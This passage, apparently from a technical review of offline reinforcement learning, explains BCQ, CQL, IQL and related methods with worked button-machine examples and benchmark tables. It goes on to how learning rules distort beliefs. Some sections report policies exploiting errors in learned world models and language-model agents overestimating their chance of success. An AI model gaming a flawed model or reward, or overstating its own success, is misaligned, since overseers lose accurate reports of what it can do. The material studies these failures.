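| Green | 80 | 3 | 3 |
| Blue | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| White | 0 | 8 | 7 |

An agent that takes the highest estimate presses red, expecting 9 but getting 1. If an unrewarded step leads to the machine and γ is 0.9, the target for that step is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, although the agent will earn only 0.9. Blue, the best button that the data support, would make the step worth 4.5. White is better still, but its estimate of 7 is as much a guess as red's 9.

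### Limiting the choice: BCQ

Tabular batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) takes the maximum only over actions that appear in the dataset for the next state. The agent then considers only green and blue, so the target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, and the data consist of whole episodes, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, which collected the data. The guarantee doesn't extend to random outcomes, because an action that was tried once and turned out well by luck also counts as recorded.

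When actions are motor forces, an agent can't look up whether the data contain exactly the same one. The deep version of BCQ therefore trains a generative network to imitate the recorded actions, and builds each target as follows:

1. The generative network proposes n actions for the next state s′, similar to those recorded in such states.
2. A second network shifts each proposal by at most Φ, in a direction that the critic rates more highly.
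3. Two critics evaluate every shifted proposal. The algorithm averages their two estimates, giving more weight to the lower one.
4. It takes the highest of these averages, multiplies it by γ and adds the reward. Both critics train towards the result.

To choose an action, the agent generates proposals in the same way and takes the one with the highest estimate.

The settings n and Φ determine how closely the agent imitates the data, and as they grow, BCQ becomes more like ordinary Q-learning. With one proposal and no shift, the agent presses green 80 percent of the time, like the behaviour policy, and earns 3.4 on average. With ten proposals, at least one is blue 89 percent of the time, and the average rises to 4.8. But if the generative network wrongly proposed red once in a hundred times, ten proposals would include red about 10 percent of the time, and a hundred would include it 63 percent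 of the time.

On simulated robots, BCQ matched or outperformed the behaviour policy in every test, including one where an expert had acted randomly 30 percent of the time. Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, did better than BCQ only when the data came from an expert without these random actions.

### Lowering the values: CQL

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the agent free to choose any action but changes what the critic learns. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual squared error, so that training minimizes

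α ( E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_D[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ E_D[ (Q(s,a) − target)² ]

Here E_π averages over the actions the current policy would take in the recorded states, and E_D averages over the actions in the dataset. The penalty lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises the values of recorded ones. If the policy takes each action as often as the behaviour policy did, the two effects cancel. The factor α sets the strength of the penalty.

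In the example, the policy at first presses red, so training lowers the estimate for red. The data contains no red presses to raise it again, so it keeps falling until it is below the estimate for white. The same then happens to white, and the policy switches to green and blue.

Suppose the policy presses green and blue equally often and α is 1. Write π for the probability that the policy presses a button and π_β for the button's share of the recorded presses. The estimate for a recorded button then settles at

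true value − α(π/π_β − 1)

For blue this gives 5 − (0.5/0.2 − 1) = 3.5, and for green it gives 3 − (0.5/0.8 − 1) = 3.375. The policy's estimated value is the average of the two, about 3.44, which is below its true value of 4. But the estimate for green alone is above that button's true value of 3.

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's estimate of the policy's average value in each recorded state is no higher than the true average if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error in the data. This lower bound is not guaranteed for the value of each action. Leaving out the term E_D[Q(s,a)] would extend the bound to every action, but it would lower both estimates in the example by another 1. The proofs cover tables, linear approximators and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

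Bootstrapping compounds this shortfall just as it compounds overestimates. Kumar and colleagues compared predictions with actual discounted returns on three hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were too low by 43.2, 10.9 and 7.5. Predictions from the version that bounds every action's value were too low by 151.4, 22.9 and 156.7. Taking the lowest of several critics' estimates, as clipping does in online agents, gave predictions that were at least 3.7 million too high with two critics and still thousands too high with twenty.

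### Keeping untested actions out of the target: IQL

BCQ and CQL both still use the critic to evaluate actions that may not be in the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids this during training. IQL learns a separate value V(s) for each state, using only the recorded actions, and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q(s,a).

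If V(s) were the plain average of the recorded actions' values, the machine would be worth 3.4, and the agent would learn only how good the behaviour policy was. IQL instead fits V(s) with an expectile loss, which treats positive and negative errors differently. With u = Q(s,a) − V(s), the loss is

τu² if u is positive, and (1 − τ)u² if u is negative

At τ = 0.5, this gives the plain average. At τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V(s) is too low as when it is too high. The best fit for the machine then satisfies

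0.9 × 20 × (5 − V) = 0.1 × 80 × (V − 3)

so V is 4.4. With τ at 0.99 it is 4.9, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches 5, the highest value among the recorded buttons. The guesses for red and white never enter the calculation.

Learning V separately also keeps the agent from mistaking a lucky payout for a good action. The earlier button pays 10 one time in ten and is worth 1 on average, but an expectile taken directly over its payouts, with τ at 0.9, would be 5. IQL first averages over the payouts by fitting Q with an ordinary squared error, and only then uses the expectile to compare actions.

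The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))), so it copies better actions more often. It presses blue 65 percent of the time when β is 1 and 99 percent of the time when β is 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that an offline agent can improve on its data without maximizing over unsupported actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in a small U-shaped maze, with data from one good route and 99 random ones. A method that learned only the average value of the recorded behaviour performed badly, because its value estimates shrank too quickly with distance from the goal. IQL with τ at 0.95 learned nearly correct values and a much better policy. But a high τ makes learning harder. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting it too high cut IQL's total return by 16.2 percent.

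Zhang and colleagues also change which action enters the target, but they allow actions that are not in the data. Their method scores actions by the lower of two critics' estimates and shifts the policy's next action slightly towards one with a higher score. The shift shrinks to zero over training. They report that the method improves two existing offline methods, but it still depends on the critics' estimates differing where they are wrong.

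### How the methods compare now

Many studies test offline methods on D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. In 2021, Kostrikov and colleagues found that CQL and IQL did about equally well on nine locomotion datasets. On six AntMaze datasets, where a four-legged robot must combine parts of different recorded routes to reach a goal, IQL averaged 63.0 and CQL 50.6.

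Newer methods outperform both in locomotion. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) compares its method, CPQL, with eight others on 29 datasets. The table gives average scores for six of the nine methods. MCQ is less pessimistic than CQL, and EPQ penalizes values only in states where the data cover too few actions.

| Method | Locomotion (15 datasets) | Robot hand (8) | AntMaze (6) |
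|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| MCQ | 79.2 | 15.5 | 46.4 |
| EPQ | 79.6 | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

Kim and Oh ran some of the older methods themselves and took other scores from earlier papers, so small differences mean little. The AntMaze scores for CQL and IQL are the same as those from 2021. The comparison doesn't include BCQ. Still, CQL's locomotion average is well below those of three methods that apply pessimism more sparingly.

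CPQL keeps CQL's penalty but builds its targets from several recorded steps in a row. For step i of a recorded episode, the target is

targetᵢ = rᵢ + γ[ (1 − λ) Q(sᵢ₊₁, a′) + λ targetᵢ₊₁ ]

Here a′ is the policy's action. The setting λ determines how much weight goes to what happened next rather than to the critic's estimate. Suppose λ is 0.7. For the step before the machine, the recorded presses average 3.4 and the critic's guess for red is 9, so the average target is 0.9 × (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3.4) = 4.6 instead of 8.1. This reduces the overestimate before any penalty applies, so a smaller α is enough.

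The same mixing makes good policies look worse. If the policy always pressed blue, the target would be 3.5 instead of 4.5. Kim and Oh therefore warn that one-step targets may work better when the data are poor, although CPQL scored higher than CQL and IQL on all three datasets of random actions.

### What pessimism costs

All three approaches steer the agent away from white as well as red, so it gets at most 5, although white would have given it 8. Tuning α or τ can't solve this, because the data don't show which of the two guesses is right.

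Pessimism can also suppress good actions that are in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL in effect maximises a policy's return in a model built from the data, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. With α at 1, the best policy under this objective presses blue only 36 percent of the time. It would press blue 2 percent of the time if blue had made up 1 of the 100 recorded presses instead of 20. Lowering α to 0.2 in the original example makes the agent press blue every time.

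This fits a result in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random data. CQL's scores on two simulated robots fell as the share of random data rose. But a larger share of random data also makes expert actions rarer, which could hurt other methods too, so the drop alone doesn't show how much harm CQL's penalty did.

One method lets the policy move further from the data while keeping the learning targets close to it. TD3+BC, a simple offline version of TD3, trains an actor to choose actions that the critic values highly but that stay near the recorded ones. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* replaces this actor with a chain of up to four. The first stays near the recorded actions, and each later actor stays near the one before it. The first actor supplies the actions for the critic's targets,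 and only the last acts in the environment.

The study varied a setting that controls how far the whole chain may move from the data. Over nine locomotion datasets, the chain of four averaged 69.1 at low settings, 79.9 at middle settings and 41.4 at high settings. TD3+BC averaged 66.6, 41.9 and 19.3. The chain therefore tolerates a much wider range of settings, though it also fails when the policy moves too far from the data.

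The gain doesn't seem to come from anchoring each actor to the one before it. When the later actors were all anchored to the first one instead, the average score was 0.73 points higher. In a separate check, the first actor's actions were closer to the recorded ones than TD3+BC's were, while the last actor's were further away. This doesn't fully explain the results, because with IQL's critic, whose targets never depend on an actor, longer chains still helped on some datasets and collapsed on others.

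Another response is to be pessimistic about all the actions together instead of one at a time. Suppose one critic values the green button at 2 and the blue button at 6, while another values both at 4. A policy that presses them equally often is worth 4 according to either critic. If we take the lowest estimate for each button, we get 2 and 4, and the policy seems to be worth 3, which is lower than either critic's estimate.

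Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by defining a set of plausible combinations of values for each state. The target uses whichever combination in the set is worst for the policy as a whole. If the set contains only the two critics' estimates and mixtures of them, the policy keeps its value of 4. They report that this is more robust than taking the lowest estimate, in both small tabular tasks and continuous ones.

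### When a pessimistic agent goes online

Designers often train an agent on existing data first and then let it continue learning in its environment. Value estimates that are far too low can make the agent perform worse when this second phase begins. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained four offline methods on a task in which a robot picks up an object using camera images. All four reached about the same level offline. When online learning began, CQL's performance dropped, and it needed a lot of interaction to recover. The other three improved only slowly.

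CQL's values had been far below the true returns. When new data arrived, the values rose sharply, and performance recovered over the same period. Low values can cause the drop in performance. Suppose a strong penalty has lowered blue's estimate to 0.5, and the other estimates are lower still. The agent presses red once online and gets 1. Red now looks better than blue, so the policy moves from a button worth 5 to one worth 1. It returns to blue only after new presses of blue have raised blue's estimate.

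Cal-QL stops pushing down the values of the policy's actions once they fall below the behaviour policy's average return, which is 3.4 for the machine, so a reward of 1 no longer looks attractive. Nakamoto and colleagues call such values "calibrated", meaning only that their scale is realistic. The term has a different meaning when applied to stated probabilities. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

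IQL, which doesn't push values down, adapted well to online training in tests by Kostrikov and colleagues. On one medium-sized maze, a million online steps raised its score from 72 to 95, while CQL's fell from 23 to 0. On the simplest maze, however, CQL improved from 70.1 to 99.4, slightly more than IQL's final 96.0.

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, offer a different explanation for the initial drop. They took an agent's network weights before and after online training, mixed them in different proportions and measured how well each mixture performed. In a kitchen task and a door-opening task, all the existing methods they tested had mixtures that performed worse than the original agent. The same methods also got worse at the start of online training. In a hopper task, three of the four methods showed neither problem. Larger datasets didn't prevent the drop, even when they contained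 enough data to learn an optimal policy.

They conclude that online training often has to pass through a region of poor policies to reach a better one. The results from mixing the two sets of weights support this explanation but don't prove it, because training need not follow a straight line between them. Their method, SMAC, trains the critic so that its estimates rise in the directions where recorded actions become more common, especially actions from successful episodes. In all six tasks, SMAC moved to online learning without a drop in performance. In four of them, it reduced the total reward lost during online training by 34 to 58 percent compared with the best existing method.

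Cal-QL was one of the methods whose performance dropped in the kitchen task, which suggests that keeping value estimates on a realistic scale isn't always enough. This is compatible with Nakamoto and colleagues' result because they continued with Cal-QL in the second phase, while de Lara and Shkurti switched to a standard online algorithm, soft actor-critic.

Kim and Oh provide more direct evidence that pessimism contributes to the problem. When they trained with CQL and then switched to soft actor-critic, a larger α led to a larger drop. Their own method either avoided the drop or recovered from it quickly. Cal-QL also avoided the drop but improved much more slowly than their method.

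### What a pessimistic agent's values imply about the world

BCQ's values would be correct for a machine that had only a green and a blue button. CQL's values would be correct for a machine with different payouts. If the policy being evaluated presses green and blue equally often, green would have to pay 3.375 and blue 3.5 for CQL's values to be correct. Blue's payout is lower than the real one only because the behaviour policy rarely pressed blue. If the recorded shares of the two buttons were swapped, blue would have to pay 5.375 and green 1.5, even with the same machine and the same policy being evaluated.

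The penalty doesn't correct the estimated transition probabilities either. In the proof by Kumar and colleagues, the model's probabilities still come from the dataset, as they do in the batch MDP. If a button won on its only recorded press, a large penalty may keep the agent from pressing it, but it doesn't improve the agent's estimate of how often the button wins.

IQL's values are low for another reason. Its estimate of 4.4 for the machine would be correct for a policy that presses blue 69 percent of the time on the real machine. With β at 3, the agent presses blue 99 percent of the time, so IQL underestimates how well the agent will do.

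Underestimates are often safer than the overestimates they replace. If a hospital's agent undervalues an untested treatment, patients may miss an improvement, but if it overvalues one, it may harm them. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, CQL's policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most a margin that shrinks as the data grow. This guarantee helps little if the recorded behaviour was bad, or if conditions change and only an untested action would work.

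Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Chenreddy and Delage describe a machine that wears out in ten stages, with an operator who decides when to replace it. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very large dataset contains little about running a worn machine. A pessimistic agent trained on this data would give running a worn machine a low value. It might give the same low value if worn machines had often broken down in the data, so we can't tell from the value alone whether running one is dangerous or merely untested.

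## Can a learning rule distort beliefs about the world as well as values?

With enough records of every action, the transition probabilities of a batch MDP approach the real ones. But some learning rules can give an agent a false picture of the world even with unlimited data, or make it act as if it had one. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take the sure reward. Four mechanisms can make it gamble instead. They differ in whether they distort the agent's estimate of the gamble's value, its estimate of the odds of winning or its stated confidence.

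### Inferring actions from success

Control as inference treats a decision problem as a probability problem. The designer assumes that the agent does well and works out which actions are likely under that assumption. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the standard version. Each step counts as a success with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward, so a higher reward makes success more likely. (Rewards must be zero or less, but subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing the result.) By Bayes' rule, the weight of any course of events is its real probability times exp(total reward).

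If every action has only one possible result, the course of events with the highest reward gets the highest weight, as it should. With random results, a lucky outcome can dominate. The two options in the example have these weights:

sure reward: e¹ = 2.7

gamble: 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ = 14.8 + 0.9 = 15.7

If both options were equally likely beforehand, the inferred policy gambles 85 percent of the time. Winning contributes 14.8 of the gamble's total weight of 15.7, so the inferred chance of winning is 94 percent instead of the actual 10 percent.

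Ninety-four percent is the correct answer to the question the designer posed. If we hear that someone bought a lottery ticket and is now rich, we can conclude that the ticket probably won, but that is no reason to buy one. The agent's mistake is to rely on the inferred outcome when choosing an action. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

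In 2023, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, gave a formula for the inferred transition probabilities in long tasks:

p*(s′|s,a) ∝ p(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′))

Here p is the real probability, V(s′) is the value of the next state and β sets how strongly rewards count. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the gamble's odds of winning by e⁵, or about 148, which changes them from 9 to 1 against to 16 to 1 in favour. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the sure reward look better, but it also makes the agent choose almost at random, so the agent still gambles 49 percent of the time.

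The same tilt makes the agent underestimate dangers. If a path carries a 10 percent chance of a fall that lowers the reward by 5, the inferred chance of falling is below one in a thousand. Arriojas and colleagues showed this problem on a grid where wind can push the agent into traps. The agent that used the inferred probabilities failed to predict how often it would fall.

This mechanism distorts the transition probabilities that the agent plans with, which in turn distorts its values. The value of an option here is the logarithm of its weight, so the agent values the gamble at 2.76 although it is worth 0.5. If the agent took its stated probabilities from the tilted dynamics, they would be wrong too.

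### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to search for the closest match to the inferred distribution among those that keep the true transition probabilities. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Only the policy can now change, and the best policy maximizes the expected reward plus its own entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. In the formula for action values, a plain average over next states replaces the logarithm of an average of exponentials:

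before: Q(s,a) = r + log E[exp(V(s′))]

after: Q(s,a) = r + E[V(s′)]

The gamble is then worth 0.5 and the sure reward is worth 1. The agent takes the sure reward 62 percent of the time, since e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5) = 0.62. Its chance of winning the gamble stays at 10 percent.

Recent work still needs this constraint or a substitute for it. Rawat presents it as the standard correction, and *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that without it, the inferred dynamics are biased towards high-value states. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls such optimism a known challenge for planning by inference.

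Arriojas and colleagues kept exact inference by changing the problem beforehand. If the model starts with a 0.075 percent chance of winning the gamble, the tilt toward success brings it back to exactly 10 percent. Adding about 0.4 to the gamble's reward then restores its value to 0.5. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead proposes inferring which policy is best, rather than which events would accompany success. For a single choice with random rewards, this gives the same action probabilities as Levine's remedy.

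Other researchers deliberately tilt the dynamics an agent plans with towards good or bad outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) gives an example with three options: a certain reward of 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, and a 10 percent chance of 10. The second option has the highest average reward, 2. Tilting towards good outcomes leads the agent to choose the 10 percent chance of 10, while tilting towards bad ones leads it to choose the certain reward. With a strong enough tilt towards bad outcomes, the agent plans as if the 50 percent chance of 4 were only a 2 percent chance.

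Their agent learns two models of its environment, one that fits recorded experience and one that departs from it to favour good or bad outcomes. An agent can therefore plan with inaccurate probabilities while storing accurate ones, so biased planning alone doesn't show that the agent lacks an accurate model of the world.

Fixing the dynamics doesn't make every inferred probability correct. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue object that the usual framework ignores what the agent doesn't yet know. They describe a chain of states that ends in a reward of either +1 or −1. Both are equally likely at first, but the reward is the same in every episode, so a single visit would reveal it. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent can leave at any point. Soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on the usual framework, leaves half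 the time at each state, so the number of episodes it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Their method accounts for uncertainty about the reward and goes straight to the end in the first episode.

### Policies that copy lucky episodes

An agent can also learn by imitating successful behavior. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, trains a network on recorded episodes to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. The designer then asks for a high return, and the agent takes the actions the network predicts.

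Suppose the agent took the sure reward in half the recorded episodes and gambled in the other half. Every episode that returned 5 contains a gamble, so an agent asked for a return of 5 always gambles and earns 0.5 on average. More data doesn't help, because losing gambles return 0 and never appear among the episodes that returned 5.

Such a policy doesn't have to store a value or a chance of winning. The 5 is a request, and it becomes an overestimate only if the designer treats it as a forecast. But the agent's behaviour would be right only in a world where the gamble usually wins. This mechanism therefore affects the beliefs we can infer from the agent's behaviour, even though the agent may not store any false number.

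In 2022, two groups tested how much harm this does. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a car following another. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last moment, and the other half it speeds away. The agent earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The methods compared include Trajectory Transformer, which uses a learned model to search for sequences of actions and outcomes with a high predicted return.

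| Method | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best recorded driver's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, request tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
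| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 78.5 | 100% |

When asked for the highest return in the data, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. Villaflor and colleagues' method learns one model of the driver and another of the surroundings, then picks the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. It nearly matched the best driver in the data, which averaged 78.6. The drawback of planning for the worst case is that the method would turn down even a 90 percent chance of a return of 5 in favour of a sure 1.

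The effect was less clear in a more realistic driving simulator. In a town that wasn't in the training data, Decision Transformer with the highest request completed 92.0 percent of routes, against 95.3 percent for behavioural cloning, but Decision Transformer's results varied a lot between training runs. It outscored behavioural cloning on a harder set of routes. IQL, which averages over random outcomes before comparing actions, did best in the unseen town, completing 99.0 percent.

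Asking for a lower return doesn't always solve the problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task in which one action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third of the recorded episodes with a return of 1 came from this second action. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17.

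Paster and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent reliably achieves a requested outcome only if knowing that outcome wouldn't change the odds of what the environment does next. A return of 5 fails this test, because knowing it raises the chance of having won the gamble from 10 to 100 percent.

Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a quantity that passes the test:

1. It sorts the episodes into groups, so that knowing an episode's group reveals the agent's behaviour but doesn't help to predict the environment's random outcomes.
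2. It calculates the average return of each group.
3. It trains the policy to predict actions from these averages.

In the original example, the gambles would form one group with an average of 0.5 and the sure rewards another with an average of 1. An agent asked for 1 would then take the sure reward.

In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81 percent of games, CQL 70 percent and Decision Transformer 57 percent. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps didn't help Decision Transformer. In Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes left one column open, ESPER's average score was 0.99 out of 1. The paper reports Decision Transformer's best score as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table, so the size of ESPER's advantage there is uncertain.

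A high return may also mean only that the opponent in the recorded games played badly, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out. An earlier remedy targets the best return the agent can secure against a strong opponent, but it estimates that return accurately only if the game has no random transitions.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces the failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the designer wants. Suppose an episode counts as a success with probability equal to one fifth of its reward. The sure reward then succeeds 20 percent of the time and the gamble 10 percent. An agent that copies the successes takes the sure reward two thirds of the time, which raises its average reward from 0.75 to 0.83. Every successful gamble in the data still won, but this no longer misleads the agent,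 because each option's success rate is proportional to its average reward. The agent still changes its behavior too cautiously, since it continues to gamble a third of the time.

Conditioning on success can also make an agent expect too little of itself. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a runner choosing between a ridge and a forest. The ridge path forks, and one branch always succeeds while the other always fails. Every forest path succeeds three times in four. The conditioned policy takes the ridge only 40 percent of the time, because the ridge would succeed half the time if the runner's later choices were random. Yet at the fork, the same policy always picks the successful branch. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining such a policy on its own actions reduces this error and raises its return. After one round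 of retraining in this example, the policy takes the ridge 47 percent of the time.

### Planners that exploit a learned model

Trajectory Transformer's search can choose the gamble even if its model gives the correct odds, because the search selects outcomes the same way it selects actions. It keeps the sequences with the highest predicted return, including the one in which the gamble wins.

Planners can also make mistakes when their model is wrong. Suppose an agent's model overestimates the chance of winning a gamble, putting it at 30 percent. A planner that averages properly over outcomes will still value the gamble at 1.5 and take it. Comparing more plans makes such mistakes more likely, because of the optimizer's curse.

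*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. A model that put the chance of winning at 15 percent would be wrong but harmless here, because the gamble would still look worse than the sure reward. But the paper proves that when the agent can choose from all policies, including those that change over time, the model must put some pair in the wrong order unless it ranks all of them correctly or rates them all equally. Planning only a limited number of steps ahead can keep the harm below a chosen level.

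*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, October 2026) shows how far a policy's success in a learned model can diverge from its success in the real environment. Kieto trained a policy inside a learned model of a video game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's towers. Training a policy this way is a gradual form of planning, since each update favours behaviour that scores well in the model. Kieto tested the policy in real games after every update, but never trained it directly on those games.

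In early runs the policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to 8 or fewer within four to six updates. During one such collapse, reward inside the model correlated with real wins at only 0.23, while the number of kills in real games correlated with them at 0.84. The policy was learning to avoid fights. The model over-rewarded heroes for collecting experience points in safety, and the training reward penalized deaths.

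The model predicted the right number of fallen towers on its training data, but 1.79 times the real number on games played by the final policy. Continually retraining the model on the policy's newest games lowered this ratio to 1.16. With everything else unchanged, policies trained in the retrained model won 58.2 percent of real games, compared with 49.0 percent for those trained in the original. After Kieto also removed the penalty for deaths and kept the policy close to the best version so far, the final policy won 70.2 percent. All these wins came from one side of the map. Neither this policy nor the game's built-in opponent could win from the other side.

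Like the DreamerV3 experiments, the figure of 1.79 shows that a model can be wrong about the situations a new policy reaches. It doesn't show that the final policy learned to exploit the original model's errors, because that policy was trained in the retrained model. The repeated collapses are better evidence of exploitation.

*PiL-World* (2026) ran the same robot policy in reality and in two learned video models, on three object-sorting or stacking tasks. The imagined and real success rates differed by an average of 63.2 percentage points in an earlier model and 12.0 in the new one. The policy was fixed, so these figures measure the errors that training in the model might exploit. They include errors in both directions, so they don't show that the models overestimated success.

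Two methods are designed to keep policies from exploiting such errors. *WoVR* (2026) starts imagined episodes close to the decisive moments of a task, so errors have fewer steps in which to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to imagined episodes that look unreliable. It reached an average success rate of 63.7 percent on simulated robot tasks, compared with 56.8 percent for an earlier method that trained in a learned model.

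A model that leaves out randomness can be misleading too. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model that predicts a single next state with one that adds errors drawn from the recorded data. The single-state model gave higher rewards in training but poor ones in the real task. When the errors were added, rewards in training and in the real task were similar, provided there was enough data.

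Random noise in imagined rewards is less of a problem if the agent averages over it. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On Training in Imagination* for REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Noise that averages to zero leaves the average policy update unchanged, and more imagined episodes reduce the remaining variation. But a fixed error in the model recurs in every episode, so more episodes don't cancel it.

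Not every planner exploits its model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a few steps ahead and replans after each action. On a task where a jointed pendulum has to swing upright, its predicted returns were close to its actual returns. The paper attributes this to the short planning horizon and frequent replanning. The result comes from a single task, and the model may be less accurate on others.

Search inflates the predicted return of the chosen plan, which is a value, the first sense of belief. It doesn't change the model, which is a picture of the world, the second sense, but it determines which of the model's existing errors affect the agent's behaviour. Any probability of success the agent calculates for its chosen plan will tend to be too high until real experience corrects the model, as in Kieto's retraining.

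### Learning faster from good news

A learner can become too optimistic even about a single option, with no selection at all. Suppose it raises its estimate V by a fraction α₊ of the difference when an outcome is better than expected, and lowers it by a fraction α₋ when an outcome is worse. If the option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the average change in V is

p α₊(1 − V) − (1 − p) α₋V

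The estimate comes to rest where this is zero:

V = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

If a learner uses the same learning rate for wins and losses, its estimate V of the chance of winning settles at the true probability p. With a rate of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, its estimate for a fair coin settles at 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, because at that point a win raises the estimate by 0.075 and a loss lowers it by the same amount.

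The rule multiplies the odds of winning by the ratio of the two rates, which here is 3, so a 10 percent chance of winning looks like 25 percent. The gamble then seems to be worth 1.25, more than the sure reward. Neither more experience nor lowering both rates in proportion removes this bias. The estimate settles at an expectile, the same statistic IQL uses, with τ at 0.75. Here the expectile is applied directly to random payouts, which IQL avoids doing.

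Overestimation first distorts the learner's value estimates. When the only possible rewards are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the value is also the learner's estimate of its chance of winning, so the learner has a false belief about the world as well. A learner that separately counted wins and losses could still estimate that chance correctly.

Some studies suggest that people learn this way. Lebreton and Palminteri (2023), in *Motivated beliefs may root in biased (reinforcement) learning*, summarize several they worked on. In one 2017 study, people repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols that paid money with different probabilities. For most participants, a model with two learning rates explained the choices best, and the rate was higher for better-than-expected outcomes than for worse-than-expected ones. A later review found the same pattern in tasks where people tried to avoid monetary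 losses or electric shocks, and in studies of monkeys and rodents.

A 2023 study also asked people how sure they were of their choices. Those who favoured good news more strongly when learning were more overconfident. The learning rule could produce this result. Suppose two symbols each win half the time and both estimates start at 0.5. If someone keeps choosing the first, its estimate drifts towards 0.75 while the other stays at 0.5. A person who judged their choice by the gap between the two estimates would feel sure they had found the better symbol, although neither is better.

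An older explanation is that people ignore bad news to protect flattering beliefs they value. Lebreton and Palminteri argue that the asymmetry is more basic, because it also appears in simple choices between symbols and in other animals. A rat, for example, seems unlikely to have a flattering belief to protect. The two explanations are compatible, since people might both learn asymmetrically and want to think well of themselves.

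Habit is a more serious alternative explanation. Someone who tends to repeat their last choice, whatever the outcome, will often stay with a symbol after a loss. In a model with two learning rates, this can look like weak learning from bad outcomes, and habit would explain the animal results just as well. Maximization bias is another possible explanation, because it affects even people who learn equally from good and bad outcomes. Neither directly explains why people who learned more unequally from good and bad outcomes were also more overconfident, but a correlation across people can't show that the learning rule caused the overconfidence.

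Asking people to estimate the odds would help separate these explanations. After many trials with a fair symbol, someone with learning rates of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses should put its chance of winning at about 75 percent, while someone who only repeats choices out of habit should say about 50 percent.

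## Are language-model agents overconfident, and is reinforcement learning the cause?

A language-model agent works on a task by issuing commands and reading the results. When researchers ask these agents to estimate their chance of success, the estimates are usually too high, but there is less evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause.

### Predicted and actual success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Claude models with greater general ability overestimated less, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most of the models still gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't.

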